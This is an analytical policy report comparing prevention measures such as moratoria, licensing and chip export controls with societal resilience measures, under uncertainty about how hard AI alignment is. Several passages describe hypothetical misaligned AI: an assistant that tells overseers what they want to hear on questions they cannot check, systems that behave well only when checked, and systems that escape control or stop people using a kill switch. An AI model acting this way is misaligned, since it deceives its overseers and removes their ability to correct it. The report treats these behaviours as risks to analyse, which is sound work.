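# Prevention or Societal Resilience: Choosing When the Difficulty of AI Alignment Is Unknown

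## The choice, its terms and the measures on offer

Prevention and societal resilience are two broad responses to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Prevention means keeping people from building or spreading dangerous AI systems. Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, whatever AI systems exist. Governments, foundations and AI companies put money and effort into both. People disagree about how much should go to each, mostly because nobody yet knows how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems do what people intend.

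Suppose a government has one budget to spend and time to pass one bill, and its adviser must decide how to use them before anyone knows how hard the most capable AI systems will be to control. The bill could limit AI development by requiring licences to train the largest models or by authorising the government to join an international halt. The budget could go to hospitals that run old software, programmers who maintain the code those hospitals depend on, and laboratories that watch for unusual disease outbreaks. If the systems turn out to be easy to control, the hospital spending will have been worthwhile and the limits will have deprived the country of useful technology. If they turn out to be impossible to control, patched hospital software may help very little.

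Money and law are only partly interchangeable here. A licensing regime costs the treasury little, since the companies under it and their customers bear most of the burden, while hardening hospitals takes appropriations every year. The two compete directly for legislative time, technical staff and public attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a commentary on the American reaction to Anthropic's AI model Mythos, warns that a focus on keeping advanced models away from bad actors may divert political and financial resources from patching and better infrastructure.

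### What the terms mean

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Alignment difficulty is the amount of technical work this takes for a system of a given capability, anywhere from almost none to more than anyone can do. This report calls alignment hard if the techniques available when someone builds a very capable system are not enough to align it, and easy if they are enough, even if they only narrowly succeed.

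Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system as their tool. A misaligned system can do harm even when no user intends it, because the system's aims differ from the intended ones. Easy alignment would not end misuse, since a system that reliably does what its user intends will also do so for a fraudster. Developers train their models to refuse bad requests, but in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that these refusals will stay brittle. A request for a persuasive email gives a model no way to distinguish a marketer from someone phishing for passwords. The harm from misuse therefore depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

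The dispute concerns systems well beyond ordinary chatbots. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as top humans in nearly everything. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, an idea that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as incoherent in its usual form. They still agree on a good deal with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes a rapid advance to superhuman AI. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups' joint essay in Asterisk in November 2025, calls alignment unsolved and says people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The groups disagree about strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage the effects of AI, whereas the forecasters expect those controls to fail as systems grow superhuman.

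Forms of prevention differ in how well they work if alignment is hard. Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose spread cannot be reversed because anyone can download their parameters. A moratorium is an agreed halt to building AI beyond a set level of capability, and it binds all developers, including the leading ones. Nonproliferation lets a few developers continue, which does not help much if no available technique can align the system they are building, even if they are careful. Licensing would then work only if the regulator refused every applicant, which would amount to a moratorium.

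### Where the dispute comes from

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the underlying contrast in *Anticipation versus Resilience*, a chapter of *Searching for Safety* (1988). Anticipation is control by a central mind that tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning the sale of certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, as when a biomedical industry can create new drugs for new diseases. He thought resilience was the worse strategy only if people knew what would go wrong, when, how and how much, and acted on that knowledge.

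That test is difficult to apply to hard alignment. Those who fear it can say roughly what would go wrong, but not when, by what route or at what level of capability, so on Wildavsky's conditions they should prefer resilience. Yet his preference for resilience depends on people being able to learn from setbacks. He held that organisms and organisations can hardly become resilient without experiencing adversity, and a catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it. Wildavsky also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His argument therefore puts the burden of proof on those who favour prevention, but does not rule it out for AI.

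In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) widened the contrast to four approaches, sorted by whether authorities act before or after harm and whether they permit or restrict a technology. Under risk analysis, regulators estimate the danger of something like a new chemical in advance, then allow it within limits. Under precaution, they hold a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe; the paper's example is the genetic modification of flu viruses. Under liability, those responsible for harm pay afterwards, as when an autonomous car crashes. Under resilience, authorities let a technology go ahead and prepare to limit the damage; the paper's example is artificial intelligence.

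Marchant and Stevens put the flu virus under precaution because its escape could be catastrophic and irreversible, and they granted that serious, irreversible risks make the case for precaution much stronger in general. They put AI under resilience because the danger from superintelligence seemed to them "diffuse and distant", a forecast they made in 2017. In the joint essay of 2025, the three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. By Marchant and Stevens's rule, anyone who shares those dates and thinks alignment is likely to be hard would put AI under precaution too. The resilience measure they had in mind for a harmful AI application was a "kill switch", which works only if the system cannot stop people from using it.

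Some of this literature treats the two strategies as complementary. *Re-Imagining Risk*, a study of pesticides, industrial safety and synthetic biology, argues for adding both to conventional risk analysis, with prevention to avoid a risk altogether where possible and resilience to build the capacity to respond to whatever happens anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the first detailed treatment of the subject for advanced AI, similarly asked governments to complement control over AI systems with adaptation in the rest of society, partly because falling costs allow ever smaller developers to build advanced models.

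Narayanan and Kapoor went further in April 2025, proposing resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. They reject nonproliferation because they think governments could not enforce it and that it would concentrate AI in a few companies, creating single points of failure. They cite as a precedent the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when many machines shared the same flaws.

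The opposing side holds that a superintelligence nobody can align could cause human extinction, leaving no society to recover, so states must stop anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and verify compliance because the parties do not trust one another. A public statement of October 2025, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, demands a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

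### Where adaptation can interrupt the path to harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to its effects into five stages. Someone develops the capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm leads to a wider impact such as deaths, economic loss or damage to national security. Measures at the first two stages change which AI systems exist or who can access them. Adaptation applies to the last three stages and reduces the damage without changing the capabilities or their spread.

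Avoidance is the form of adaptation that acts earliest. It makes people less able or less willing to attempt a harmful use, either by denying them a resource they need or by threatening credible punishment. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the consequences if it does.

One of their examples is close to the adviser's problem. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to find weaknesses in the computers that run a city's power grid. Avoidance here means international agreements that help police track and prosecute such groups, and monitoring that catches intruders before they act. Defence means AI tools that find and patch the same weaknesses first, and networks for operators to share news of attacks. If the grid still goes down, hospitals switch to backup power, engineers restart the system using a procedure they have practised, and a compensation scheme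 spreads the cost.

Measures late in the chain require the least foresight. A hospital generator protects patients whether a cyberattack, a storm or a failed transformer cuts the power, and nobody has to know in advance which AI model an attacker will use. But these measures help only after some of the damage is done. Measures early in the chain can prevent the whole loss if someone correctly guesses which use to block.

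Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme to help people think of measures, and do not claim that the ones they list would work. Its limits are clearest in their example of gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand high-stakes decisions to AI systems until humans can no longer oversee them. They suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles, on the model of antitrust enforcement, but this works only while the agencies still have the power to do it.

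They compare adaptation with climate policy, where countries both cut emissions and build flood defences, and they cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. That figure reflects what funders chose, so it doesn't show what the right ratio is, even for the climate. Road safety is a more instructive comparison. Bernardi writes in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter piece for AI Resilience, that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But several of those measures changed the car itself, and the equivalent in AI would be changing the model. The improvement also came after decades of crashes, each small enough for the survivors to learn from.

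### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" more broadly than Wildavsky or Marchant and Stevens did. For them it includes reducing both the severity of harm when it occurs and the likelihood that a shock will lead to harm. A shock might be a sudden gain in what attackers can do, the release of an open-weight model, or the theft of a company's model, none of which necessarily hurts anyone by itself. A measure that keeps a shock from causing harm therefore counts as resilience, even though it takes effect before anyone is hurt.

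Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups and describe three of the groups as no-regret, meaning that they help "regardless of the future of AI". These measures therefore help whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard.

- The broadest group protects the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labour markets.
- A group of prerequisites builds the capacity to make policy and technical defences at all: research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
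- A group of direct protections includes early warning systems, defences against risks that researchers have already identified, incentives for defenders such as software developers to adopt AI, compulsory reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- The remaining group would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It includes competition between developers, open model releases, wide availability of AI for defence, and a diversity of regulators in place of a single one.

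Calling a measure "no-regret" means that it is worth having in any future, but does not indicate how much it would help. A free press is a no-regret measure, yet it would be a weak safeguard against a misaligned superintelligence. A programme for equitable labour markets could use up the adviser's whole budget without making hospitals any harder to attack. The label removes a reason to hesitate, but it does not rank the measures against one another or against a moratorium.

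For the last group, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend proceeding cautiously for now, while being more ready to change course if the trajectory of AI changes. This advice suits some of the measures better than others, because not all of them can be reversed. A government can stop subsidising competition, and it can merge its regulators again within a year or two, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. An adviser who accepts the recommendation therefore still has reason to decide separately on open releases of the most capable models.

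The line between the direct protections and the last group is also not sharp. Giving AI to defenders could belong to either group, depending on whether it goes to known recipients or to everybody. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a restricted programme of this kind in May 2026 in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The programme gives vetted developers and American government partners access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI presents this as resilience, but it also limits access, since people outside the vetted group do not get the model on the same terms.

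### Eleven measures compared

The table sorts measures that governments, companies or researchers have adopted or proposed. Each verdict compares a world where the measure is carried out as designed with the same world without it, and does not account for what else the money could have bought. The verdicts in the hard-alignment column also rest on the assumption that developers can build very capable systems, since the difficulty of aligning such systems would do no damage if nobody could build them.

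| Measure | What it stops | When it acts | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International moratorium on superintelligence | Anyone building beyond a set level of capability | Before development | Harms: delays the benefits | Helps for as long as it holds |
| Licences to build or distribute powerful AI | Entry by unapproved developers | Before development and diffusion | Mixed: less misuse, more concentration | Helps fully only if the regulator can refuse everyone |
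| Export controls on chips | Large-scale training in the targeted countries | Before development | Does little, or mild harm | Helps a little, by slowing some developers |
| Alignment research | Systems with unintended aims | During development | Helps, though less of it is needed | Helps if results come in time |
| Vetted access to specialist models | Misuse by outsiders, while defenders get the tool | At diffusion | Helps | Does little: the system already exists |
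| Transparency rules, audits and whistleblower protection | Concealment of dangerous capabilities and failures | From development onwards | Helps | Helps, by giving warning |
| Open model releases | Concentration of AI; defenders' lack of access | At diffusion | Helps where defenders gain more than attackers | Harms: nobody can recall the model |
| DNA synthesis screening | Purchase of dangerous genetic sequences | Before harmful use (avoidance) | Helps | Helps against one route to harm |
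| AI-assisted testing and patching of hospital and grid software | Break-ins | Before the initial harm (defence) | Helps | Helps against weaker systems; uncertain beyond them |
| Disease surveillance | Unnoticed spread of an outbreak | After the first infections (remedy) | Helps | Helps against one route to harm |
| Backup power and redundant infrastructure | Deaths that follow an outage | After the initial harm (remedy) | Helps | Helps in limited failures; does nothing after a full loss of control |

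Only the moratorium and open releases switch between helping and harming depending on how difficult alignment is, so the adviser's estimate of that difficulty matters most for these two measures. For patching, disease surveillance and backup power, the estimate changes only how much the measure helps. How much these three would help against a misaligned system far more capable than its opponents has not been established, and the word "helps" in their rows should be given little weight until that is known.

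In the easy-alignment column, the verdict on open releases depends partly on how quickly capabilities rise. Narayanan and Kapoor's favourable view of such releases assumes that AI is a normal technology, by which they mean that it is controllable and affects society slowly. If capabilities rose quickly while alignment stayed easy, anyone, including terrorists, could download an obedient and very powerful tool, and the verdict would depend on the offence-defence balance in each field. Restrictions on access would then look better than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, even if no system escaped human control.

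Some of the resilience measures already have large funding commitments. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to defending essential services against cyberattack, under the programme described in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Not all of it is cash, since the sum includes subsidised access to OpenAI's models, training and technical support. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's philanthropic counterpart, has also chosen resilience for its next major programme, as Zaremba explained in *Resilience in the age of AI*. An adviser with public money to spend would want to know what such programmes leave uncovered before funding the same work.

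### Two borderline measures

Alignment research is preventive because it aims to keep dangerous systems from existing, but it doesn't limit anyone's freedom to build. It is hard to place in the existing schemes. Bernardi and colleagues count training methods that produce safer outputs as measures that modify capabilities, but in their loss-of-control example they class as defence the work of ensuring that AI systems act as people wish when people can no longer supervise them. Both camps in the joint essay want more alignment research and name the same lines of work, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

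Alignment research deserves its own line in a budget because it can change how hard alignment turns out to be, which the other measures take as given. Alignment is hard only relative to the techniques available when someone builds the system, so a sufficient discovery, made in time, moves the world from the right-hand column of the table to the one beside it. The moratorium of Scher and colleagues depends on something of the kind, since it would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, and waiting alone does not bring that about. Public funding still has to be selective. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that alignment has been instrumental in the commercial deployment of language models, so companies have their own reasons to pay for the alignment work that helps sell their products. The case for a subsidy is strongest for work on systems more capable than any now on sale.

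DNA synthesis screening raises the opposite difficulty, because it resembles nonproliferation but does not restrict AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and ask who the customer is. Like chip export controls, this denies would-be attackers a resource at the point of supply. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) nevertheless list it under resilience in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, beside tracking access to dangerous materials. They argue that AI may lower the barriers to information, but a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and governments can intervene on those now without strong controls on AI development. Bernardi and colleagues' scheme would also place screening under resilience, since its avoidance category includes limiting access to key resources. Marchant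 and Stevens would probably disagree, because for them resilience takes effect only after harm, and screening comes before it.

The most useful way to classify a measure is by what it acts on. Prevention acts on AI systems and the people who build them. DNA synthesis screening changes neither, so it belongs with resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objections to nonproliferation do not apply to it, because it does not concentrate the market for AI models or take models away from defenders. It does share the weakness of a chokepoint, since one supplier that ignores the rules can undermine the others' precautions. Screening keeps some of its value if alignment proves hard, because a misaligned system that set out to produce a pathogen might still have to obtain the DNA from someone. It would not help against an attack on the power grid.

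## Stating how hard alignment might be

"Alignment is hard" and "alignment is easy" are forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet, and most people who make them would admit to some doubt. The adviser needs to know how much doubt they have. One way to show this is to list the ways the problem could turn out and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100 per cent. Two people who do this can see where they disagree, and sometimes they disagree less than their original claims suggest.

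### From historical comparisons to scenarios

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a graph of how difficult alignment might be. Its curves showed how likely people with different outlooks considered each level of difficulty. The scale had five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American Moon programme, and P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

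*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to quantify these labels in person-years of effort. Rough estimates from language models put making steam engines safe at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo at 3.3 to 3.7 million. AI safety and alignment have so far taken somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000. The essay guesses that this work is 10 to 20 per cent done, and that in total it will take more effort than steam engine safety and probably less than Apollo.

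The same exercise shows why the labels don't work well as a scale. P versus NP has taken only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, far fewer than Apollo, yet it ranks as harder because it seems to need a new idea more than extra staff. Someone who compares alignment to Apollo thinks a large budget would solve it, while someone who compares it to P versus NP doubts that.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possible difficulty of alignment into three scenarios with different consequences for policy. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. These are mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI rates the answers according to written principles. The main dangers are then misuse and social upheaval, which are matters for societal resilience. In the intermediate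 scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large and focused research effort can avert it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

In that last case, Anthropic says, its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. That would mean arguing against its own business, so the adviser has good reason to want outside testers too. Anthropic also warns that a pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concludes that people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic world until they have sufficient evidence otherwise.

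### Ten levels in three bands

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) replaced the historical comparisons with a scale based on alignment techniques. Each level is defined by a technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation. Techniques at higher levels build on those below.

| Levels | What would be enough | Main danger |
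|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Ordinary training without bad instructions (1); human feedback (2); human feedback plus AI feedback (3) | Misuse, and careless training towards crude goals |
| 4 to 7 | Oversight that AI helps people carry out (4); better oversight that AI helps to invent (5); oversight that also inspects the model's internal workings (6); experiments on dangerous but contained systems (7) | Systems that behave well when checked and otherwise pursue something else |
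| 8 to 10 | Theory worked out before the system exists (8); a replacement for deep learning, the basis of current AI (9); nothing (10) | Systems that outgrow every earlier technique and allow no second attempt |

Martin assumes that beyond level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a system that earns perfect marks from human judges has probably learned to produce what they approve of. A follow-up from September 2024, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes a hypothetical assistant that is accurate on every question people can check. When asked whether a new economic policy will raise the deficit, it gives the answer its overseers would like, because nobody can yet show that the answer is wrong. A level 6 system would plan further ahead and answer even that question truthfully if a lie might be discovered later.

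After level 7, the assumption is that AI systems take a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in strategic awareness after which methods that worked on weaker systems fail. Researchers would be unable to learn from experiments because the systems they needed to study would be too dangerous to experiment on.

Martin placed the practice of 2023 between levels 2 and 3, with substantial research on levels 4 to 6. A fair placement for late 2026 is level 3 with parts of level 4. Developers still rely mainly on human and AI feedback in training, but they now also use automated monitors to watch what their systems do, which is a partial form of level 4. Work on levels 5 and 6 continues. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that simple forms of AI-assisted oversight had worked better than he expected, but that people had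 put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

That statement describes what developers do and leaves open what future systems will need. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He also told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman, so his assessment becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

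### Difficult for which system?

Probabilities for how hard alignment is mean little without a stated level of AI capability. Martin thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, needed only something between levels 2 and 3, and that its successor might need level 5. Someone can therefore consistently believe that alignment is easy for today's models and hard for a superintelligence.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* pictures this as a curve relating a system's capability to the complexity of the feedback needed to align it. On a gentle curve, modest improvements in feedback keep a much more powerful system aligned. On a steep one, each gain in capability requires far more complex feedback than the last. Stephen McAleese, a writer on AI safety, proposed plotting the two quantities on separate axes. The essay uses a single scale because people who think alignment is hard also tend to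 think that only very powerful AI could make the world safe. But that link is between opinions, and a government can still separate the two quantities in practice, since a moratorium limits how capable developers may make their systems and so determines which part of the curve matters.

The choice of system also matters because people may not have to align a superintelligence without help from AI. Leike has long proposed aiming for a system just good enough to do alignment research, which would then help to align its successors. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* aims for a system at least as good as top human experts. Such a system would be easier to align than a superintelligence because, at about the level of the best researchers, it is not far beyond the people checking its work, developers can keep it off the open internet, and its ideas can be useful even if it does not reveal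 everything it knows.

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he supports the plan to automate alignment research but doubts that people can leave the hardest questions to it. Aligning the automated researcher may already require answers to some of those questions, and a race between developers may leave it too little time to finish. Both steps are uncertain on his account, so a forecast should give a probability for each. If the chance of aligning the researcher is 80 per cent, and the chance that an aligned researcher finishes in time is 60 per cent, the whole plan has a 48 per cent chance of success.

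### Three observers with a hundred points each

Suppose three people each spread 100 points over the bands to estimate what it would take to align a superintelligence. An engineer at an AI company puts 70 on levels 1 to 3, 25 on levels 4 to 7 and 5 on levels 8 to 10. The adviser puts 35, 45 and 20. A campaigner for a moratorium puts 10, 30 and 60. The numbers are invented, but a person who gives such numbers has to accept some statements and reject others to be consistent.

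| Statement | Engineer | Adviser | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful training with human and AI feedback will probably be enough | Yes (70) | No (35) | No (10) |
| Something beyond such training will probably be necessary | No (30) | Yes (65) | Yes (90) |
| Oversight, interpretability and contained experiments would probably be enough, if finished in time | Yes (95) | Yes (80) | No (40) |
| There is at least a one in ten chance that lessons from weaker systems will not carry over | No (5) | Yes (20) | Yes (60) |

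The adviser agrees with the campaigner that present training is probably inadequate, and with the engineer that more research of the current kind could probably make it adequate. If they had debated whether alignment is "hard", they would have missed both points of agreement.

None of the three has yet given a probability of hard alignment. Alignment is hard when the techniques available at the time are not enough, so this probability also depends on how quickly research advances. If techniques for levels 1 to 3 will be ready and those for levels 8 to 10 will not, the probability of hard alignment is the points on levels 8 to 10, plus the points on levels 4 to 7 multiplied by the chance that techniques for those levels come too late.

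If that chance is 40 per cent, the engineer gets 15 per cent (5 + 0.4 × 25), the adviser 38 and the campaigner 72. If developers move faster and the chance of being late rises to 80 per cent, the figures rise to 25, 56 and 84. The adviser now thinks hard alignment is more likely than not, even though their beliefs about the problem itself haven't changed. Extra time would help on levels 4 to 7. The adviser puts 45 points on those levels and the engineer puts 25, so a delay that researchers used well would be worth more to the adviser.

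A spread also shows when someone has a two-peaked view, which an average hides. One person might put 45%, 10% and 45% on the three bands, and another 20%, 60% and 20%. Both average out in the middle band, though the first person thinks it the least likely. Averaging also assumes evenly spaced levels, but Martin's are only a ranking, and he suspects large jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. Two-peaked views are common enough to matter. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* attributes such a view to some alignment researchers, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reads the "Anthropic" curve on Olah's graph as having two peaks, with the smaller one near "impossible".

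The spread also affects which alignment research deserves money. Olah suggested work that goes just beyond current practice. That is sound advice for the engineer, but the campaigner has reason to reject it, because better feedback training could make systems more capable and better at appearing aligned without solving the underlying problem. On that view, funds should go to theory or to techniques for the higher levels, even though progress there costs more and is harder to verify.

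### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, reject such probability estimates as a basis for policy. They recognise two ways to ground a probability, which are to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, or to calculate from an exact model, as a poker player does. AI catastrophe has no precise model and no past events similar enough to be useful, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size, since nonproliferation might make a catastrophe more likely.

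They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its probability reflects uncertainty about how the future will unfold, which more observation would do little to reduce.

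The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the *AI 2027* forecasters, rejects the distinction between the two kinds of risk. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for such a war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put either event at 0 or 100 per cent, and everyone else has to argue about base rates and how far to depart from them. The forecasters concede that AI is the harder case, but consider the difference one of degree.

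The AI Futures Project also argues that great uncertainty does not justify acting as though there were no danger. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and expected a pandemic. Others thought this required too many unproven assumptions, and they were wrong. The example is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not tell governments to ignore misalignment. They ask for research to reduce the uncertainty and for policies that remain useful if their own assumptions fail. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is inferring that they advise setting speculative risks aside.

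The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, but astronomers could still give it a credible probability, 2 per cent, because they had a model of its orbit. The problem with alignment is that it has no equivalent of the orbital model, and the forecasters' reply does not supply one. The reply shows that zero is no better grounded than the other estimates, but not that 38 per cent deserves more trust than 25 or 55.

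An adviser who is unsure how hard alignment is can honestly give a range, for example that hard alignment is between 20 and 60 per cent likely, and then check whether the decision changes within that range. If it does not, a more precise estimate is unnecessary. If the range includes the break-even probability, above which prevention is worth more than resilience, better evidence would be worth seeking.

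Ranges are more informative when their author links them to particular mechanisms. At the start of 2024 Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that misalignment arising from a model's initial training on text would be a catastrophic problem. For training on long tasks that reward results in the world, such as running a company, he gave 20 to 25 per cent. By late 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent because larger models had not shown the problem. He still considered long tasks the greatest concern, since developers had done little such training. Readers can dispute each judgement separately, which is harder with a single overall estimate, such as the extinction risk given by David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Transformer reports that he cut his estimate from 40 to 50 per cent down to 5 to 8 per cent in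 January 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This part of their objection would apply however much forecasting improved. A licence law restricts freedom and so needs a justification its opponents can recognise, whereas a grant to secure hospital software restricts nobody. The adviser may therefore demand stronger evidence for the law than for the grant, even at the same probability that alignment is hard.

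### Failing at an easy problem

Hubinger thinks that if alignment only requires training away faults that people can easily detect, developers can do it, though they could still fail. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* is less optimistic. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and the first steam-powered vehicle followed in 1769. Its builder, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, left out brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. In the essay's thought experiment, the reader has to build that vehicle, and any mistake is fatal.

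It describes two ways to fail. In one, techniques that worked on the last model fail on a superintelligence. A little tinkering would fix them, but the system escapes before anyone can try. A reader objected that alignment would then have been harder than the steam engine by definition. The objection is sound, because alignment is hard if the available techniques do not carry over to the system that matters.

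This objection does not apply to the essay's other route, in which a developer knows how to align its system but skips the work because it takes time and a competitor is close behind. The outcome is a catastrophe even though alignment was easy. Transformer reports a related point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks safe AI is possible but does not expect companies to reach an acceptable level of risk without regulation.

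The probability that alignment is hard is therefore different from the probability of disaster. If the adviser puts the chance of hard alignment at 38 per cent, there is still some risk within the other 62 per cent that a developer neglects a solution it already has. More alignment research would do little to reduce that risk. Outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and licences that require known precautions might reduce it a good deal, so the case for some prevention does not rest entirely on alignment being hard.

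### Alignment without guarantees

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence challenges the idea that alignment has a solution at any level. Großmann argues that human values and intentions do not provide one stable target, because they conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Großmann also argues that even with a fixed target, no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Finally, systems that are each aligned can still do harm together, for instance when automated filings overwhelm an office built to handle submissions from people.

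The argument about targets is weaker when alignment is defined by what developers and users intend. Großmann replies that intentions are ambiguous too, and that after an accident almost any bad result can be called unintended. He proposes fixing the target in advance, which developers can do at least for narrow tasks.

The claim that alignment is unsolvable is weaker than level 10 on Martin's scale. The mathematical results behind it concern the worst case, and Großmann grants that they leave room for success in restricted settings. On Martin's scale, a technique only has to work well enough to reduce the danger, which does not require proof for every conceivable input. Großmann answers that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million tasks and performs a hundred million tasks a day will fail about a hundred times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a failure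 does, since society can absorb a hundred bad invoices a day but might not be able to absorb the escape of one superintelligence.

Großmann concludes that governments and companies should invest in resilience now, without waiting for a solution that may never come. This follows for harms that people can notice and repair, and it holds even if alignment is easy. For a superintelligence, the same premises could equally support a moratorium, since it is unwise to build a system that nobody can certify if its first serious failure would be irreversible. But those premises would also make the moratorium hard to end. If it could be lifted only once alignment was solved for good, then on Großmann's account it would last forever, so its drafters would instead have to state how much remaining risk they would accept.

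## Judging whether resilience would hold if alignment failed

If alignment is hard, a serious failure is more likely and may also be harder for society to absorb. Unlike a flood, a misaligned AI system can plan and adapt to what defenders do, and it may already be running inside the hospitals and power companies that have to respond.

If alignment is hard, failures are both more likely and harder to contain, and the two effects multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that if alignment is easy, there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure over some period, and society would be unable to contain one such failure in ten. The chance of an uncontained disaster is then 0.5 per cent. If alignment is hard, the chance of a failure might be 50 per cent, and society might be unable to contain eight in ten, which makes the chance of disaster 40 per cent. Someone who assumed that defences work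 equally well in both cases would put the second result at 5 per cent and spend far too little on prevention.

### What resilience depends on

Resilience works only if defenders have time to notice an attack, the harm is survivable, and the defenders and their tools are trustworthy. Whether these conditions hold depends on the adversary, which could be a person using AI as a tool, a misaligned agent of modest ability, or a misaligned superintelligence.

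Human attackers usually give some warning, because they have to buy materials, recruit helpers and learn from their mistakes. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, writes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had gained more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and tried several times to use chemical and biological weapons. The cult killed dozens of people, far fewer than it intended. With AI, attackers may give less warning. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they point out in their 2026 essay that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a new technology.

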